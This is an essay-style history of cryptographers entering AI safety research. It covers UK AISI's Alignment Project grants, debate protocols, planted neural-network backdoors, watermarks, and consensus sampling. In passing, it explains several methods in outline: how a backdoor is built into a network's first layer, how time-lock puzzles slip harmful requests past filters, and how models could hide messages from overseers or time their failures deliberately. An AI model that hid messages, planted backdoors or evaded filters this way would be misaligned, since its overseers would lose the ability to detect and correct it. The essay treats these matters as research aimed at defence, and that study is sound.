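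The questions about backdoors come from papers discussed earlier. One, an open problem from ARC's paper, is to find a natural class of functions that people can efficiently defend against backdoors but can't efficiently learn from random examples. Another is to find a method that requires less special structure than the best-known construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, which needs a network that uses cosines. Bogdanov and colleagues partly achieved this in a 2026 paper. The recommended reading includes Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper and later work by Goldwasser and Greg Gluch. UK AISI was offering to fund research that cryptographers had already begun, which might help them continue and give newcomers somewhere to start.

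Shafi Goldwasser was also one of the fund's seven expert advisers, along with Andrea Lincoln, the complexity theorist who appears to have contributed to the early stages of ARC's backdoor paper. In statements for UK AISI, both supported the search for provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason was that a solution to alignment has to be "robust to optimization pressure", meaning it must hold up when a capable system is in effect searching for ways around it. Goldwasser and UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had both spoken at the Simons Institute's safety workshop in April 2025, three months before the fund's launch. That may be how she came to advise the fund, but its organizers would have had good reason to ask her anyway.

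UK AISI received more than 800 grant applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before outside experts reviewed them. In February 2026 it announced 60 awards, about one for every 13 applications. The funded projects were in only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the £27 million total works out to an average of £450,000 per project.

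UK AISI and Stanford University have highlighted five of the projects, and none of the named leaders is a theoretical cryptographer. UK AISI chose three to illustrate the fund's range:

- Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems.
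- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable.

The other two involve Stanford researchers in management science, statistics and electrical engineering, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. One of them, by Benjamin Van Roy, is a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerous system, so the fund did support theory. These five awards are a poor guide to how many of the other 55 went to cryptographers, because UK AISI picked its examples for variety and Stanford was publicising its own staff.

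The short application period probably favoured people who already had a project in mind. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*, six weeks after the launch. A cryptographer who first heard of the fund in August would have had to learn what alignment researchers wanted, find a problem and write a proposal before the start of term.

In February 2026 UK AISI promised to open another funding round that summer. By August it had closed applications and considered a similar program "unlikely" in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Theorists who need several years to develop a new line of work and train students in it may hesitate to rely on a fund that changes its plans within six months.

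### Debate between two stronger systems

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the Alignment Project's page on the field, deals with the problem that as AI systems become more capable, people will have to supervise work they can't check themselves. In 2018, before the fund existed, Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed *debate* as a solution. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either decides which has won.

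In a simple version using chess, two programs give different answers about whether White can force a win from some position. A beginner can't analyse the position but can have the programs play it out, each taking the side its answer favors, and see who gets checkmated. If both play perfectly, the one with the right answer wins. The beginner has to follow only one of an enormous number of possible lines of play.

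Theorists already knew this idea from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier can check a powerful prover's answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. In a debate, a second prover gives the verifier similar help because it has a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. Irving and his colleagues showed that a judge with limited time could also settle any problem in PSPACE through debate, provided that both debaters played perfectly.

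Perfect play in a game like chess may require searching exponentially many positions, and an honest debater without that much time could lose to a liar. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this problem in their 2023 paper on *doubly-efficient* debate, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes as a new formal model of debate. "Doubly efficient" means that the verifier does little work and the honest prover does a reasonable amount. The term comes from research on checking outsourced computations, a field that includes the 2008 result by Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum mentioned earlier.

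Suppose that a person could in principle answer a question by following a procedure with a million steps, some of which call for a human judgement. For instance, someone reviewing all the medical evidence about a drug would have to decide many times whether a particular study was relevant. Two AI systems carry out the whole procedure, using their predictions of what the person would say, and disagree about the result. The debate then goes as follows:

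1. Debater A states its answer and describes where the procedure stood after half a million steps.
2. Debater B says whether the mistake is in the first half or the second.
3. They repeat this with the half that B chose, and continue until only one step is left.
4. The person checks that step.

Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so a million steps take about 20 rounds. If A's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong. B has run the procedure too, so it can compare A's description of the halfway point with its own and choose a half that contains a mistake. If A is right and describes each halfway point truthfully, B can only lead the person to a correct step. Either way, the honest debater wins and the person judges only one step. The honest debater needs little more computation than the procedure itself, even if its opponent has exponentially more.

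The paper also covers judgements that come out "yes" only with some probability, since people don't always agree. The debaters then argue about the probabilities, and the judge settles a dispute by asking for several judgements. The number needed depends on how sensitive the procedure is. Suppose that changing every probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. The judge then has to know a disputed probability to within about 1/K, which takes on the order of $K^2$ judgements. For K = 10 that is about 100, however many steps the procedure has. But if small errors at every step add up, K could be as large as the number of steps. With a million steps, $K^2$ would be a trillion, and it would take less work for the person to carry out the procedure without help.

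The theorem also applies only if an honest system can carry out the procedure in a reasonable time. When it can't, a dishonest debater can use what alignment researchers call an *obfuscated argument*, one that contains a mistake nobody can find. Let N be the product of two large secret primes, as in RSA encryption. A debater claims that N has no factor below its square root and divides the range into two halves, claiming that neither contains a factor. Its opponent can quickly test that N isn't prime, so it knows one of the claims is false. To say which, it would have to learn roughly where the factor is, and by repeating this it could factor N. (In this case the judge could run the same quick test, but most disputed questions don't come with one.)

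UK AISI recommends a 2025 paper in which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras reduce this problem. One debater divides a claim into parts, and the other only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent. One assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. An argument about a secret factor might not be stable.

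Aaronson's objection that "this AI will do what I want" isn't a mathematical statement applies to debate too. Doubly-efficient debate partly avoids the problem because the procedure can rely on a person's judgement where there is no formal definition. But somebody still has to write the procedure and have reason to think that a million small judgements would add up to the right answer about whether an AI system is safe. The theorem shows that a person can check the result of a procedure, whether or not the procedure is sensible. Aaronson still hopes for "something exciting" from this approach.

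Even a system trained to win debates might not be safe, because the training would at best make it honest in all but a small fraction of cases. Learning theorists usually treat those failures as random, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model could choose when they happen. With a failure rate of one in a million, a system that made a million decisions a day could fail just once a day, when it mattered most. The bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example faced a similar problem with its loan classifier.

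### Meetings by invitation

Safety groups were holding meetings for outsiders before most of this money was available. In February 2023, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University ran a two-day alignment workshop in San Francisco for 80 people. The organisers were trying to reach leading machine learning researchers, and only one of the 25 listed speakers, Boaz Barak of Harvard, was a theoretical cryptographer by the rule used earlier for the Simons Institute's speakers.

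Judging by its title, Barak's talk argued for concentrating on the medium term, for the sake of both alignment and usefulness. He didn't talk about cryptography. The talk helps to date his interest in alignment, because he was discussing it with safety researchers nearly two years before his first known safety paper with OpenAI, which appeared in December 2024. OpenAI therefore can't have introduced him to the subject. The workshop may not have either, since the organisers presumably invited him because he already had something to say about it.

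Aaronson was already eight months into his leave at OpenAI when he gave his short talk on backdoors, so the workshop can't have drawn him into AI safety. It did let him present a problem from cryptography to people who studied AI systems. If any of the 80 attendees found it useful, then cryptography influenced AI safety through the workshop. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, later continued the series for a similar audience.

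The Foresight Institute, a non-profit in San Francisco, holds meetings that more deliberately bring cryptography and AI together. However, "cryptography" at such events often means practical tools for privacy and secure cooperation. People who build those tools might have much to offer AI safety, but they aren't necessarily theorists in the sense used here.

UK AISI was more direct about wanting theorists. It held an invitation-only alignment conference in London on 29–31 October 2025 and offered some help with travel costs. Irving (2025) said in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* that a core aim was to get more experts in complexity theory and other areas of theory working on safety, "including people who have not worked in the space before". Aaronson spoke by video and used the occasion to recruit students and postdocs for Austin and to ask the audience for problems.

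Irving had posted his invitation in an online forum for users of Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. One user asked, "Why complexity theory?" Irving answered with a link to the Alignment Project's research questions. Many of the questions were about debate, because UK AISI had written in most detail about the subjects its own researchers and collaborators worked on. A complexity theorist who followed the link would have found problems in familiar terms, but a cryptographer would have found fewer, several of them from papers by Goldwasser, who was already advising the fund.

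## Who kept working on safety, and what else could explain it

A grant or a company job matters to this history only if it changed what someone went on to do. The table follows ten researchers from their first relevant work to late 2026. Relevant work covers hidden behaviour in AI models, watermarks and hidden messages in their output, defences against attackers, and alignment. Nine of the ten are cryptographers or have published with cryptographers on these subjects. The tenth, Scott Aaronson, is included as a comparison from outside the field. The last column rates each person's involvement as one paper (2), further papers (3), or a lasting post or a group of their own (4).

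| Person | First relevant work | Later work | Post | Stated motive or interest | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafi Goldwasser | Talks on trustworthy AI, 2020 | Backdoors, 2022; removing them, 2024; limits of filters, 2025 | Research group on resilience, Simons Institute | Trust in models; later, a definition of alignment | 4 |
| Vinod Vaikuntanathan | Backdoors, 2022 | Removing backdoors, 2024; course on cryptography and machine learning, 2026 | Professor, MIT | Machine learning security lacks a theory | 3 |
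| Or Zamir | Backdoors, 2022 | Watermarks, 2023; hidden messages, 2024; consensus sampling, 2025 | Tel Aviv University since 2023 | "Rigorous foundations for AI security and safety" | 3 |
| Michael Kim | Backdoors, 2022 | None known | Postdoc at Berkeley in 2022 | Renewed exchange between cryptography and machine learning | 2 |
| Sam Gunn | Watermarks, 2023 | Seven more papers on watermarks and codes, 2024–25 | Doctoral student, Berkeley | None known beyond those in his papers | 3 |
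| Miranda Christ | Watermarks, 2023 | Five more papers on watermarks and codes, 2024–25; thesis, 2026 | Doctoral student, Columbia, with stays at Google | "Practically motivated theoretical problems" | 3 |
| Neekon Vafa | Removing backdoors, 2024 | Backdoors in deep networks, 2026 | Junior Fellow at Harvard from 2026 | Cryptography's links to trustworthy machine learning | 3 |
| Boaz Barak | Alignment talk and paper on removing watermarks, 2023 | Deliberative alignment, 2024; course on AI safety, 2025 | Harvard and OpenAI | Foundations of machine learning and AI safety | 4 |
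| Sanjam Garg | Classifiers protected by signatures, 2020 | Watermarks anyone can check, 2023; survey, 2024; limits on codes, 2025 | Professor, Berkeley | Checking text without relying on the company | 3 |
| Scott Aaronson | Watermarks, 2022 | Paper with John Dunbar, 2025 | Group at UT Austin, after two years at OpenAI | Safety had become a field where he could make progress | 4 |

Only Kim seems to have stopped after one paper. But this isn't a random sample, and a cryptographer who wrote one paper on backdoors and went back to other work would be easy to miss.

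Most of the others also kept up their earlier research. Christ lists 19 papers and manuscripts in *Miranda Christ*, and six are about watermarks or the codes behind them. Many of the rest are about blockchains, anonymous communication or ways for people who don't trust each other to flip a fair coin. Vafa lists 14 papers, two of them about backdoors. Gunn still works on quantum cryptography, and the online bibliography *Sam Gunn* includes one STOC paper from 2025 on that subject and another on pseudorandom codes.

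Barak has moved furthest toward AI safety. He describes machine learning and AI safety as his focus in recent years, and since autumn 2025 he has worked part time at both Harvard and OpenAI. Goldwasser has drawn younger people into the subject. Her postdoc Głuch lists AI safety first among his fields in *Grzegorz (Greg) Głuch*, and he belongs to the resilience group.

### Zamir's four papers

Zamir has written one relevant paper a year since 2022, each time with different co-authors or none. His dblp bibliography, *Or Zamir*, shows that he also kept publishing in algorithms and combinatorics. After the papers on backdoors and watermarks, he showed in 2024 how a language model could hide a secret message in its output that nobody could detect by reading the text. In November 2025, he and Adam and Yael Kalai published a partial defence against this kind of hidden message.

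Their method, *consensus sampling*, uses several models, some of which are safe, though nobody has to know which. It picks one at random to write an answer, then computes the probability that each model would write that answer. Suppose that two of three models are safe and the third writes an answer with a password hidden in it. The third model might have a 0.3 probability of writing that answer, and each safe model a probability of $10^{-6}$. The method divides the average of the two lowest probabilities, $10^{-6}$, by the average of all three, about 0.1, and releases the answer with the resulting probability, one in 100,000. If all three models were equally likely to write the answer, the method would always release it. After a rejection, it tries again, and it declines to answer after R failed attempts.

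The probability of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the two safest models. If those models give one harmful answer in a million and R is 10, the limit is one in 100,000. The guarantee holds for any definition of "harmful", so nobody has to settle on one first. But even harmless language models can word their answers so differently that the method would often return no answer.

The paper acknowledges support for Zamir from UK AISI's Alignment Project, which announced its awards in February 2026. His interest was nearly four years old by then, so the grant can't have started it, though applying for the grant in 2025 may have affected his choice of problem.

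Zamir's descriptions of himself also differ. His university home page, *Or Zamir*, lists his fields as algorithms, data structures, combinatorics and graph theory. The Foresight Institute's page, also titled *Or Zamir*, has nearly the same text but adds cryptography and "foundations of (provable) AI safety". The home page lists no papers after 2024, so it may be out of date. He may also describe his work differently to an organisation interested in AI safety.

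### Advisers, students and ordinary visits

Personal ties, rather than a safety program, could explain many of these collaborations. Aaronson mentions that Gunn was his undergraduate student in Austin. Gunn and his co-authors knew of Aaronson's watermark from his blog, which a former student would be especially likely to read. But many other theorists read it, and Aaronson doesn't claim to have suggested the problem to Gunn.

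Judging by the dates, Christ may have met Zamir at Columbia and Gunn in Berkeley before the three wrote the first undetectable watermark paper. Zamir was a visitor at Columbia in 2022–23, while Christ was a doctoral student there. Christ spent spring 2023 at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, where Gunn was a student, and the three submitted their paper that May. She had come for a program on meta-complexity, unrelated to AI safety. If she and Gunn met there, the institute helped start this line of work by accident, more than a year before its language model program opened. They may just as well have known each other already.

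Christ was back in Berkeley in summer 2025 for the cryptography program that Daniel Wichs helped to organise. That year, she and Wichs published a paper on improved pseudorandom codes with Gunn and two others. The timing makes it a little more likely that Wichs joined the group through a conversation at the program.

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, who wrote the paper on removing backdoors, had close academic ties. Shafer, in *Jonathan Shafer*, names Goldwasser as his doctoral adviser and Vaikuntanathan as his host at MIT. Vaikuntanathan also advised Vafa.

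At Google, Christ also worked with people she could have known through her university. *Tal Malkin* lists both Christ and Mariana Raykova among Malkin's former doctoral students. Raykova supervised Christ at Google together with Jonathan Katz, who had co-written the red-and-green watermark. Google paid for Christ's time there, but she might well have worked with the same people without that funding.

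Ties like these are easy to find in a field as small as theoretical cryptography. Barak's former postdoc Guy Rothblum co-wrote the filtering paper, and Barak's former student Mohammad Mahmoody co-wrote Garg's 2020 paper, but neither fact shows that Barak was involved in those projects. Christ's blockchain papers also have recurring co-authors. Personal ties help explain who joined a project, but they explain much less about why the project was on AI. They don't explain Goldwasser's 2020 talks, and Aaronson's job at OpenAI grew out of a public exchange on his blog.

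### Before and after ChatGPT

Six of the ten had started by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Garg and Goldwasser were working on related questions in 2020. Vaikuntanathan, Kim and Zamir posted the backdoor paper with Goldwasser in April 2022, and Aaronson devised his watermark later that year. Christ, Gunn, Barak and Vafa started after the release.

The change looks larger when we count papers. Together, the ten wrote two papers of the kinds in the table before the release (Garg's on classifiers and the one on backdoors) and at least 17 after it. But ten of those 17 are about watermarks or the codes used to build them. Only two are about planting or removing backdoors, one from 2024 and one from 2026, so ChatGPT doesn't seem to have sped up that work much.

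The release is a better explanation for the watermark papers. Christ, Gunn and Zamir submitted theirs about six months later, amid news reports of false accusations against students. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* lists false accusations among its reasons, along with disinformation and *model collapse*, in which models get worse from training on text that other models wrote. These worries would have been much less pressing if few people had been using language models.

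Even here, the dates don't establish the cause. Aaronson described his watermark publicly in the same month that ChatGPT came out, so Christ and Gunn could have been responding to either or both. Barak was already moving towards machine learning before the release, having taught a Harvard course on the foundations of deep learning in spring 2021. But his talk on alignment came less than three months after the release, so ChatGPT could have influenced his turn to safety. Vafa had an adviser who was already working on backdoors before the release.

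ChatGPT may also have drawn cryptographers in indirectly, by prompting others to set up workshops and grants for theorists. Most of these came after its release, and the people who organised and funded them were reading the same news as the cryptographers. A cryptographer who went to a workshop in 2024 and then wrote about AI may have done both because of ChatGPT.

### Problems that suited the tools they had

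Vafa's path shows how a cryptographer could move toward AI safety by following problems that suited him. In 2022 he, Vaikuntanathan and Aparna Gupte published a proof that continuous learning with errors is as hard as ordinary learning with errors, a standard basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. One of the 2022 backdoors depends on the continuous version, so he was an expert on part of the theory of backdoors two years before he wrote about them.

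His 2026 paper also started from a question that would interest a cryptographer. A common way to compress data is to multiply it by a matrix A of random numbers, which roughly preserves the distances between data points. Vafa, Vaikuntanathan, Andrej Bogdanov and Alon Rosen had found that no efficient algorithm can produce two different whole-number inputs that A maps to nearly the same place. The next question was whether the person who picks A could plant such a pair. It turns out that they can, by choosing A so that $Az\approx 0$ for some secret vector z. Then for any input x,

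$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax.$$

If A is the first layer of a neural network, the later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, so they give almost the same output.

Bogdanov and colleagues found it remarkable that such an ordinary part of machine learning had this property. Cryptographers normally have to design their systems around rigid mathematical structures, and small changes can make those systems insecure.

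Goldwasser's filtering paper also uses a familiar tool, the *time-lock puzzle*, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. An attacker can put a harmful request inside one, so that a large model can open it but a filter that uses less computation can't. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan had co-written a 2016 paper on building such puzzles. Yael Kalai told MIT CSAIL that cryptography can help "any place where you need adversarial thinking".

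This explains the choice of problems better than personal ties or ChatGPT do, and it covers most of the papers in the table. It doesn't cover Barak's work on deliberative alignment, which hardly uses cryptography. It also explains little about the timing, because time-lock puzzles date from 1996 and digital signatures are older. And most cryptographers have similar tools but haven't written about AI safety, so something else must have drawn in those who did.

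### Whether this is safety work

The table counts work on watermarks as relevant, but some alignment researchers wouldn't. They have told Aaronson that they care about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not about stopping undergraduates from using ChatGPT to write term papers. Without watermarks, Christ and Gunn would drop out of the table, and Garg would keep only his 2020 paper.

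Aaronson replies that watermarking raises the general question of whether one can "stamp" an AI so that people can always recognise what it produces. Translation removes his watermark, so he would like to mark the ideas instead of the words, but he doesn't yet know how to define that mathematically.

In his 2023 interview with Aaronson, Filan asked how stopping students from cheating on their homework would help with the largest risks from AI. Aaronson answered that if researchers can't even stop GPT from giving bomb-making advice, they have little hope of aligning something smarter than people. He compared work on the smaller problems to progress on P versus NP, where theorists have solved many problems that probably had to be solved before the main one, though nobody knows how much work remains.

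Filan then raised a harder objection, that the frightening problems may appear only in systems that can deceive the people checking them, or that do work nobody can easily evaluate. Aaronson replied that he expected AI systems to get better at deception gradually. Someone had asked GPT for a sorting program that treated the number five differently without making this obvious in the code. GPT wrote a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five. Researchers could learn from clumsy attempts like this before they faced competent ones. Aaronson conceded that if the change came abruptly, it sounded as though "we're doomed".

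That argument works better for research on deception than for watermarks. Aaronson's watermark is in the software that picks a model's words, so it wouldn't help against an AI that had escaped the company's control and was running without that software. A watermark in the weights would be harder to lose, but the existing proof covers only changes made by people, not by the model itself.

Later work gives Aaronson's side better support. Ball and colleagues consider a filter that rewrites suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. They prove that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of edit, a filter limited to such edits can't always remove a hidden harmful request. Zamir went from watermarks to secret messages, which an AI system might use to get around its overseers, and then to a way of limiting such messages. So the theory of watermarks has proved useful for problems that alignment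 researchers do care about, although a mark's robustness is a drawback when the person trying to remove it is responsible for safety.

Theorists also disagree about what to call the subject. *Security* is the traditional name, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) uses it for a study of attacks on AI agents, though its stated goal is to improve both safety and security. *Trust* is common among people who work on backdoors. Neekon Vafa of the Harvard Society of Fellows describes his interest as "trustworthy machine learning", and Bogdanov and colleagues worry that a few companies train models whose users can't check them. They also point out that their backdoor could prove who trained a model. The trainer would reveal the secret vector z, and anyone could check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an all-zeros input.

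Ball and colleagues use *alignment* to mean making a model's outputs consistent with human preferences, a definition broad enough to include stopping people from getting bomb-making instructions. Zamir and the Kalais distinguish such *misuse* from *misalignment*, in which an AI understands what people want but pursues different goals. They consider their method particularly suitable for misalignment. By their definitions, a person who sneaks a harmful request past a filter is misusing the model, so much of the filtering paper would be about misuse.
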